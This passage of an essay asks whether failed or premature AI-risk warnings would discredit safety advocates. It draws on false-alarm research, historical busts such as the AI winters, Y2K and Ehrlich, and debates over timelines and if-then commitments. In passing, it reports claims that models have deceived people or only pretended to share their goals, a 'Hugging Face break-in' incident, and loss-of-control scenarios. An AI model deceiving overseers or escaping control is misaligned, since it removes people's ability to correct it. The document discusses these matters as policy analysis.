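Explaining a particular failure may be more useful. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, says that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to later warnings as well as before. The explanation presumably has to give them some reason to trust the next warning. Nautilus describes Carnation, a town below a dam near Seattle. When the dam's alarm failed for the sixth time, in August 2023, the town declared a state of emergency and implored Seattle officials to fix the alarm. Residents who know that faulty equipment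 caused the earlier failures have little reason to trust the next alarm if nobody has fixed the equipment.

Organisations may also not know what to do with probabilities. The University of Reading's *How Luxembourg flood warnings went without action* describes forecasts that institutions delayed or filtered out because their procedures weren't designed for uncertain information. An official who hears that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date may likewise wait for more certainty before acting.

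Losing trust doesn't always change what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment on 1,707 people that created a difference in trust of about half a standard deviation between two groups. The group with more trust was no more willing to keep its distance from others or wash its hands, and was slightly less willing to be vaccinated. If AI is similar, people could lose trust in AI forecasters and still want AI companies regulated.

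### Messages about AI

Experiments on AI messages mostly measure how people respond to a new warning, rather than to one that seems to have failed. The largest study tests the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

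The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would fit the charge that such warnings distract from those harms. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

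This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract ordinary readers, but it isn't evidence about legislatures or funders. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle how the warnings affect institutions' priorities, research funding and regulators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people's beliefs about catastrophe are distinct from their beliefs about present harms. A bust might therefore make people doubt warnings about extinction without making them less worried about deepfakes or job losses. But the experiments only tested the effect of adding warnings, and discrediting a warning may not have the opposite effect.

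In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They say a test on 1,063 people supports this. Some of them work for campaign organisations, so they have practical experience but also an interest in the result.

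Other studies come closer to varying who gives the warning or how soon the danger is supposed to arrive, but they don't isolate the effect of either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among 89 people at a Harvard event, the share who strongly agreed that AI existential risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent during the event. There was no comparison group, and the audience was already very worried. Before the event, 57 per cent put the risk at 40 per cent or higher.

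*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. One was by Stuart Russell, and another was from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner presents a vivid scenario of the near future. Any difference in the experts' reactions could come from the author, style or argument as well as the predicted date. To isolate the effect of a short timeline, researchers would have to compare warnings that differ only in the predicted year.

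### How to test the effect of a bust

Students in the road-salting game learned after each decision whether the temperature had fallen below freezing, but someone who hears that AI could escape human control may wait decades to learn whether the warning was right. The students also saw dozens of forecasts from the same program, whereas someone who makes forecasts about AI may have only one or two important predictions that can be checked within ten years.

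A more basic difference is that participants in the weather games could see that a warning had failed, whereas a fall in AI share prices doesn't show that a warning about AI has failed. The harm to advocates therefore depends on whether people mistake the fall for a failed warning, and the weather experiments can't measure how often they would.

A direct test would vary share prices and AI capabilities separately. Each participant would first read one of three versions of a warning from an AI researcher. One would say that AGI will arrive within two years, another would give a 20 per cent chance of that, and the third would mention no date. Participants would then read a fictional news report set just over two years later, when AGI has not arrived. In the report, AI shares would have either halved because of rising interest rates or held steady, and the latest models would have either disappointed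 people or kept improving.

Pairing each of the three warnings with each of the four reports would make 12 groups. Afterwards, participants would say how much they trusted the researcher, how likely they thought a loss of control was, and whether they would support a safety rule that slowed AI down. They could also respond to a statement from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) that future AI systems may harm people in ways that people are unable to control.

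For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each. An effect of 0.2, the size that Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found, would require 400 people per group, or 4,800 in all. That is the size of Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. Testing whether a stated probability halves the damage would take several times as many.

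If the fall in share prices alone made participants think AI was less dangerous, they would be treating a bust as a failed warning. If only the disappointing models had that effect, the results would support Piper's prediction, and the participants' reaction would be partly reasonable. If participants trusted the researcher less but still supported the rule, advocates would mainly risk losing access rather than public support.

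Reading about an imaginary crash is very different from losing one's savings. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a technique that might help, in which people spend about six minutes working with an AI system to write a personalised story about a policy's consequences. The researchers designed it to make distant risks feel close and tested it on science funding.

Researchers could also use the real sell-off of November 2026 by reminding a random half of participants about it, then asking everyone the same questions about AI risk. This would be cheap and wouldn't require a fictional scenario, but many people in the other half would remember the sell-off anyway, so the test would probably understate the sell-off's effect.

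A slower study would deal better with the long wait. Researchers could show each participant one of the three warnings now, setting any deadline at the end of 2027, and interview them again in 2028. By then participants would have heard from critics and journalists, who are missing from the weather games, but many would have dropped out or forgotten what they read. If a bust came before the second interview, it would affect all three groups, so the study could show which kind of warning lost the least credibility, but not how much the bust discredited the warnings overall.

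Policymakers would be harder to study because there are few of them. With 300 legislative staff split into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 standard deviations or larger. They could easily miss a cry-wolf effect as small as the one in the British experiment.

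## Earlier busts and failed predictions

Laboratory studies of false alarms follow people for hours at most, whereas a reputation can take decades to lose or recover. Historical cases cover longer periods, but so much else changes that causes are hard to identify. AI has already been through two busts. The dotcom crash, the year 2000 computer problem, Paul Ehrlich's famine predictions and a small flying-saucer group offer other comparisons, some much closer than others.

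### The AI winters

Many histories date the first AI winter to about 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a report for the British government. The government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. American military funding fell too. But Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that historians disagree about the dates and that one counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

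The second AI winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One of them saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by helping it configure orders. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. It then shrank as customers found the systems expensive to maintain and ordinary computers replaced the specialised machines that ran many of them.

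Muehlhauser asked whether past hype was a reason to discount present forecasts. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now exaggerate how much there was even then. For example, critics often quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, but 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

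The expert-systems boom was mostly about useful programs for narrow tasks. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems. When the boom collapsed, few forecasters had to defend a predicted date for human-level AI.

I. J. Good had offered several dates in the earlier period for a machine clever enough to start an intelligence explosion.

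| Year of Good's forecast | When he expected such a machine |
|---|---|
| 1959 | In about 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so between 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | 1978 |
| 1965 | More probably than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All these dates passed, but there is little sign that the winters discredited Good's concern, mainly because few people had shared it. Good was hopeful at first. He began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and mentioned only briefly that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Other researchers had set the danger aside long before Lighthill. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that judging by the machines of the day, a takeover was a distant problem if it was a problem at all.

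The first AI winter probably made the subject harder to raise. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades. That was mostly a reasonable response, because AI really had fallen short of expectations. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had explained in 1965 why the methods of the time would fail to meet them, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right. But it also meant that hardly anyone worked on how to control such machines. Other writers still took up Good's idea in the 1990s, and by 1998 Good suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

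The first AI winter therefore resembles a scaling plateau much more than the sell-offs of 2026, which came while models were improving quickly. The second is a better match for a commercial bust, except that today many people have predicted when advanced AI will arrive.

AI researchers also warned of the second winter. They coined the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the boom, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to prevent one by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". They failed, but Benjamin Todd would presumably say they were right to put the warning on record.

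### The dotcom crash

The dot-com crash is a good example of an investment bust in which the technology did not disappoint. The Nasdaq fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the number of internet users worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. People who said the internet would transform the economy were right, but many who invested on that basis lost most of their money.

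Before the crash, some people were already warning that internet companies would invade their customers' privacy and become too powerful. It is hard to establish whether the crash led anyone to dismiss these warnings, because other events could also explain why the government backed away from a privacy law. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency, asked Congress for an online privacy law. In October 2001 a new chairman, appointed by a new president, dropped the request. He said that nobody yet knew how to write a law that would work, and pointed to the confusing privacy notices that a recent law required banks to send. The September 11 attacks had also just made Congress more supportive of surveillance.

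The crash more plausibly weakened worries about market power, at least in one case. When the internet provider AOL bought the media company Time Warner in January 2001, regulators feared that the merged company would dominate instant messaging and restricted what it could offer. The company lost almost $100 billion in 2002, and the regulators lifted the restriction in 2003. They had been wrong about AOL, but the broader concern that a few companies would control how people communicate online looked much better founded a decade later, when Google and Facebook had grown enormous. Privacy also became a political concern again, and California passed a broad privacy law in 2018.

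If warnings about AI followed the same course, they would lose their audience for ten or fifteen years and then recover it. A delay that long is tolerable for harms that lawmakers can reduce later, but much less tolerable to someone who thinks people would get only one chance to keep control of a powerful AI system.

An AI bust might also weaken the biggest companies less than the dot-com bust did. After 2000, newcomers could buy fibre-optic cable very cheaply, and it lasted for decades. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology-policy scholar at Princeton, who points out that AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. He doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would help newcomers challenge big companies that can afford the latest ones. If he is right, critics of the industry's market power would have a stronger case after an AI bust than their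 predecessors had in 2002.

### The year 2000 problem

In the 1950s and 1960s programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would later read 2000 as 1900. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called the result a "worldwide collective crisis" in its report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, had been more careful in June 1998. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, he said he didn't know whether it would be a bump in the road or cause a major worldwide recession.

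Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures. Many people decided that the experts had exaggerated the danger or made it up. The committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). Bennett said there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because many of those affected were too embarrassed to discuss it (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). It later emerged that a hospital computer in Sheffield had miscalculated women's ages and given more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

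The quiet New Year in 2000 could mean either that the repairs had worked or that there had been little to repair. Comparing countries that spent heavily with countries that didn't is a better test. Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But the comparison doesn't show that all of it was, because Italy and Russia relied less on old custom-built software and could use repairs that foreign suppliers had already made.

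Supporters of AI regulation could face the same difficulty. If governments slow AI down and no disaster follows, critics could say there was never any danger. Bouchard was right to be suspicious of forecasters who credit themselves with preventing whatever they predicted, but the year 2000 problem shows that this excuse is sometimes partly true. Anyone who uses it should be able to point to specific failures that a measure prevented. Programmers could do that by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. Researchers have no equally decisive test for loss of control, although incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in provide some evidence.

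A bust is a different matter, because investors who run out of money haven't made AI any safer.

### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's bet

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reprints the passage. Famines occurred in the 1970s, but not on that scale. The New England Skeptical Society's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) attributes this to the green revolution, which greatly increased harvests.

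The historian Paul Sabin told Grist that Ehrlich would say he made such predictions so that they would not come true. That defence works for the year 2000 problem but not for the 1968 passage, in which Ehrlich said that nobody could prevent the famines.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less they would pay him. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the basket's price fell to about $424. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*.

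Simon was partly lucky. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) points out that metal prices had mostly risen in the 1970s and that he would have lost the same bet in some other decades. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered him a second bet, that fifteen trends would worsen between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and air pollution in Asia. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare.

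The Legal Planet article, by a friend of Ehrlich's, distinguishes the two bets by whether scarcity raises a market price. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people mine more of it or find a substitute. Nobody buys or sells a stable climate, so people get no price signal that they are losing it. The prices of five metals therefore revealed very little about most of the damage that worried environmentalists. Sabin agrees that the metals bet doesn't show that climate change is harmless or environmental rules unnecessary. People who thought it settled whether environmentalists were right made much the same mistake as someone who judges whether AI is dangerous by Nvidia's share price.

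Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, argues that Paul Ehrlich's failed forecasts undermined the credibility of scientists and campaigners who wanted action on climate change. The conservative judge Richard Posner accused Ehrlich of "repeatedly crying wolf", and opponents of climate policy have often cited his bet and still do. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026) used his record against later environmentalists such as Al Gore. Even Population Connection, an organisation Ehrlich helped to found, accepted in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* that too much "doom-saying" is counterproductive.

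But the environmental movement grew quickly while Ehrlich's predictions were failing. Membership of the Sierra Club, one of America's largest environmental groups, rose from 113,000 in 1970 to 165,000 in 1980 and 650,000 in 1991, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues*. Coley and Schachle (2021), in *Growing the Green Giant*, found that the club's membership between 1960 and 2016 grew with carbon dioxide emissions and under Republican presidents. Several groups lost members after 1990, the year Ehrlich lost the bet, while others kept growing. High Country News' *Some groups hot, some not* reports an explanation for the losses unrelated to the bet, that members no longer saw a clear enemy in the White House.

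Both accounts could be right, because the membership figures cover supporters, while Sabin mostly describes opponents. Failed predictions may have made environmentalism easier to attack without driving away people who already agreed with it. But Sabin's evidence is mostly quotations, and opponents of climate policy had many other motives, including money from fossil fuel companies. Some of them would have found another argument if Ehrlich had never made the bet. People also had reasons to dislike Ehrlich that were unrelated to his accuracy, such as his willingness to consider compulsory sterilisation, which The Conversation's *A long fuse* describes.

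Sabin also credits environmental scientists' warnings with helping bring about the laws that cleaned up America's air and water, and the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Simon liked to point out that American air was getting cleaner, but he didn't acknowledge that environmentalists' warnings were part of the reason.

Ehrlich is much more like people who say AI is certain to cause a catastrophe by a stated date than like people who put the chance at 10 per cent.

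### When prophecy fails

Ehrlich never stopped predicting collapse, and a famous theory seems to explain why. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area. Martin said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. No saucers came, and early that morning Martin said she had received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

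According to the book, the believers had avoided publicity until then, but now called newspapers to spread the news. Festinger and his colleagues argued that when a belief fails, people who have given up a great deal for it and have the support of fellow believers will try to convert others. Each new convert makes the belief seem more plausible, which eases the discomfort Festinger called cognitive dissonance. If this were generally true, we would expect AI forecasters who missed a date to become louder and more certain.

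Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly opened archives to show that much of the story is false. Martin's followers had sought converts for months before the flood was due, sending out prophecies, getting two letters published in a magazine and planning a book. The researchers had also interfered heavily. Riecken let the group believe that he was a spiritual figure called Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he belittled Martin's explanation, then returned and said his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens.

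The group soon broke up. Within months Martin told a magazine that she had never really expected the saucers to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither defend nor describe the prophecy. This is strong evidence that she stopped promoting it, though she may have kept quiet out of embarrassment. But she and her two most important followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, kept believing in messages from aliens. Kelly replies that the book's own standard was belief in the specific prophecy, because its authors never expected Christians to abandon Christianity when one sect's date for the Second Coming passed.

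Later researchers mostly found no surge in recruiting. Studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i sect and the Jehovah's Witnesses found that efforts to win converts stayed the same or weakened after predictions failed. Researchers disagree more about whether groups survive. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), Melton thought that failure would destroy a group organised around a single prediction, but that few groups are organised that way. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly counters that the most common outcome in the published cases is that the group dies. He also finds that groups do better when their prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on one person's revelations.

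All this is weak evidence about AI. Martin made one prediction that anyone could easily check, while most people who warn about AI give probabilities and rely on published research. Some of them may well explain away a failed prediction, as Bouchard fears, but *When Prophecy Fails* no longer gives much reason to expect it. The book is also about believers, whereas Leicht and Toner worry about how everyone else will react.

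### What the choice of cases hides

People remember Ehrlich because his failure was spectacular and his opponents kept talking about it. Suppose 100 public warnings fail, and ten of them badly damage the reputations of the people who gave them. If historians write about nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the failures they record will have badly damaged someone's reputation, although the true rate was one in ten.

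Kelly describes the opposite bias in research on religious groups. Scholars can visit a group that survives a failed prophecy, but one that collapses within a week may leave no trace. Collections of AI forecasts also have gaps. Muehlhauser noticed that about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts in the best-known collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one set of interviews. Even a complete list would be hard to score, since Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to judge.

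Looking only at failures also leaves out warnings that proved right. Someone writing about false prophets has less reason to mention the scientists who warned about the ozone layer, but any estimate of how often scientists' warnings are wrong should include them.

There are too few cases, with too many other causes at work in each, to support a firm rule, such as that confident predictions with dates do the most damage. People held Ehrlich's against him for half a century, while hardly anyone remembers Bennett's cautious one. But Good also named a year, 1978, and was completely wrong, and people remember him mainly for having the idea first.

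One possible explanation is that Good asked nobody to give anything up, whereas Ehrlich wanted smaller families and less consumption, which made him enemies with a reason to keep his mistakes in the news. People who want to limit what AI companies can build are in a position much more like Ehrlich's.

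## How advocates propose to argue about timelines

Ehrlich named a decade for the famines he predicted and said that nothing could prevent them. People who warn about an uncertain danger from AI can instead name a near date but admit some doubt, give a range of dates with probabilities, or leave dates out. They can also propose rules that apply only once AI reaches a specified capability, or point to incidents that have already happened.

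### Naming a year or giving a range

A forecast with a near date gets attention. Vice-President Vance read *AI 2027* a few months after telling the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that an interviewer then asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was pleased that Vance was engaging with the problem. Both readings are reasonable, because someone who believes that powerful AI is close may want to slow it down or to build it first.

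The drawback of naming a year is that it invites criticism when that year arrives. Toby Ord writes in his Forethought essay that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. Like Toner, he expects some of this in 2027.

Ord prefers to give the whole range. His example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo with a median date of 2030 for AGI. It gave AGI a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. (Kokotajlo's group has since shortened its forecasts.) A politician who hears only "four years" will probably think of three to five. Ord would rather they understood that AGI could come anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it arrives outside even that range.

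A range of dates is much harder to discredit than a single date, and the experiments on weather warnings suggest that people forgive false alarms more readily when they have seen a probability. But a politician can choose whichever part of the range is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. If AI progress is fast, giving a range may have made the warning too easy to ignore.

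### Leaving the date out

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks advocates spend too much time on timelines. In *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), she argues that the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that most new forecasts wouldn't change what a campaigner with a strong proposal should do. She proposes indefinitely pausing development of the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She accepts that a good forecast can still help with planning and outreach.

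Advocates who give no date can't get it wrong, so a decade of slow AI progress would harm their credibility less. But "too close" is still a rough claim about timing, and the case for a pause depends on it. If dangerous systems were forty years away, a pause that began today might forgo decades of medical and economic progress before it prevented anything. Lengthy research and treaty negotiations are easier to defend without a date, as Stuart Russell did with his asteroid example. Even then, politicians may see little reason to hurry over a problem that could arrive after they leave office.

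### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, promoted a compromise that doesn't require people to agree on timelines. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) explains that a company or regulator promises that certain protections must be in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. If the protections aren't ready, the company delays the model.

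His main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests a threshold where the model would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, more than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. A company with such a model would have to stop users from getting that help and stop terrorists from stealing the model. If it couldn't do both, it would not be allowed to release the model, or even keep it.

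An invented example shows why this might appeal to people with very different timelines. Suppose a rule requires testing that costs $5 million a year, and protections that cost $500 million but are needed only if a model crosses the threshold. A legislator who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of that happening within three years expects the rule to cost $25 million over that period. One who thinks the chance is 50 per cent expects it to cost $265 million. They could both vote for it, the first because the expected cost is low and the second because the protections may well be needed.

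It is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make a weapon with the model's help, but nobody should run it. Testers therefore use safer laboratory tasks or, more often, written questions that are easier than the real job. A model that fails the questions probably can't do the job, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can. Karnofsky suggested acting while a model still seemed some way below the threshold. He also warned that the whole approach might not be ready if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years.

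Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which influenced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

But in February 2026 Anthropic replaced many of its firm commitments with public goals. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy had pushed it to build better protections, including filters that block dangerous biological content, but had done little to create agreement about the risks. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but it couldn't show that they were dangerous either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were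 ambiguous, and better models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also said that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could provide the strictest protections alone. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps the new structure of goals, risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry.

Karnofsky had feared that much of this would happen if progress was fast. If-then commitments gave SB 53 and the RAISE Act a model for requiring companies to publish safety plans, but they did not produce a law that sets the point at which a company must stop.

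*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) has the same gap. It would have countries act together when AI comes too close to escaping control, but it leaves government safety institutes to decide how close is too close. One reader complained that this threshold was the crucial detail.

### Pointing to what has already happened

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, describes conditions that people might have set in 2020 for pausing AI, such as a model that deceives people or only pretends to share their goals. It argues that models have already done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause.

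The weakness is that nobody made those commitments. Someone writing in 2020 might have pictured a system that was both deceptive and powerful, and might not have wanted a pause over a laboratory experiment with a chatbot. Real incidents make a better argument, because a fall in share prices doesn't change the fact that they happened. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the Hugging Face break-in, and Amodei cited it when he called for slower progress.

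Incidents show that AI can misbehave, but advocates still need to argue that such misbehavior could lead to a takeover. If nothing worse happens for several years, people may decide that the incidents were ordinary software failures. If AI advances quickly, some people may not be convinced until there is an incident that nobody can contain.

| What advocates present | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
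|---|---|---|
| A near date | The year passes and critics call the warning false | The warning looks right, but there is little time left to act |
| A range with probabilities | The forecast survives, though critics may call it too vague to test | Politicians may have planned for the later dates |
| No date | There is no failed prediction, but little pressure to act | Politicians may not have hurried |
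| If-then commitments | Companies pay for tests and little else | Tests may be unclear, and companies may weaken their promises |
| Past incidents | The evidence stands, but interest may fade | Small incidents may give too little warning of large ones |

### What honesty rules out

Advocates can't just choose the row with the best results, because that may mean saying something they don't believe. It would be misleading for someone who expects AGI within three years to talk as if it were a problem for 2050, or for someone who thinks AGI is probably decades away to warn of AGI by 2027 to get a meeting.

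True statements can mislead too. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 25 years. He could truthfully tell one audience that it might come next year and another that it might take a generation. Both audiences would have reason to feel deceived if they later saw the whole forecast.

Ord also advises people to be less willing to say things that would make their position look discredited if AI takes a long time. This is good advice for people who have been exaggerating, but those who are confident that AGI is close would have to hide what they think to follow it. They can still honestly propose an if-then rule, because the rule applies whenever the danger comes, but they should answer plainly when a legislator asks when they expect that to be.

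Honesty applies to promises as well as forecasts. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, replies that he had always seen if-then commitments as a route to regulation, and had written that early versions could include escape clauses. His 2024 paper does say that. But people who heard only the employees had good reason to expect a pause. In his response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic benefited from promises that it later abandoned. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in the company, which his 2024 paper disclosed.

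### Did caution cost influence?

Soares thinks advocates have lost influence by saying less than they believe. He urged the people drafting SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, to say much more plainly that AI could cause human extinction. They didn't, and politicians such as Vance and Senator Ted Cruz talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a favour to big companies. Soares thinks this was predictable, because it would look "fishy" for people who thought everyone might die to ask for annual reports.

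He also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

A friend of Soares who had helped write SB 1047 concluded the opposite from the veto, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, which doesn't show whether its supporters had been too timid or too alarming.

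Soares's other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. That is impressive for a book with that title, but most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment publicly. Soares was also promoting the book when he wrote this. His friend was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that blunt language working in 2025 didn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

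The critic of Anthropic's policy makes a similar complaint about if-then commitments. He says that about three years earlier, he and others wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast, and to limit the computing power companies could use. He estimates that about 60 per cent of the community's talent and funding went instead into plans built on tests and conditional promises. Another commenter disputes that figure. A third, who had favoured the conditional approach, concedes that the critic's view has "aged better".

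Karnofsky disagrees. He says there was far less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, and that this counts even more heavily against asking for an immediate pause. Another commenter replies that companies help create political will, and that Anthropic's leaders should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

Seven months later Amodei asked for slower progress, though not a pause, and Trump signed a voluntary accord within weeks. This suggests that blunt public statements can change what politicians will consider. But Amodei spoke after the Hugging Face break-in and a sharp acceleration in AI progress, so the accord is weak evidence that the same words would have worked in 2023.

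### Insiders and crowds

For about a decade, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that advocates are now turning to popular video. The campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views across its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one video it paid another creator to make with it.

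Advocates disagree about what to say to this larger audience. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends starting with things people already worry about. John Sherman, a campaigner quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates "have to take side roads" through children's safety and data centres. This approach is honest if advocates also say that extinction is their main concern. If they don't, they invite the suspicion that Soares describes.

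The main argument for a broad movement is that the narrow one is small. A protest at Anthropic's offices in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First says Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and organised groups will decide what the laws contain.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that such a movement would do more harm than good. Useful safety policies change as the technology does, but crowds rally round fixed demands. A movement built in 2023 to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable goal. Campaigners also can't see extinction risk fall, as they can with road deaths, so other causes could easily take over the movement. He also fears that politicians will decide that donors manufactured the public's concern. He prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or young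 people.

Two cases give him some support. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Humans First, now chaired by a former Tea Party leader, was a spin-off from the Center for AI Safety, according to The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026). An opponent could use that history to question whether it is a grassroots group. But voters backed limits on data centres in November 2026 for their own reasons, so popular anger about AI will affect policy whether or not safety advocates try to organise it.

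### Allies who think AI is overhyped

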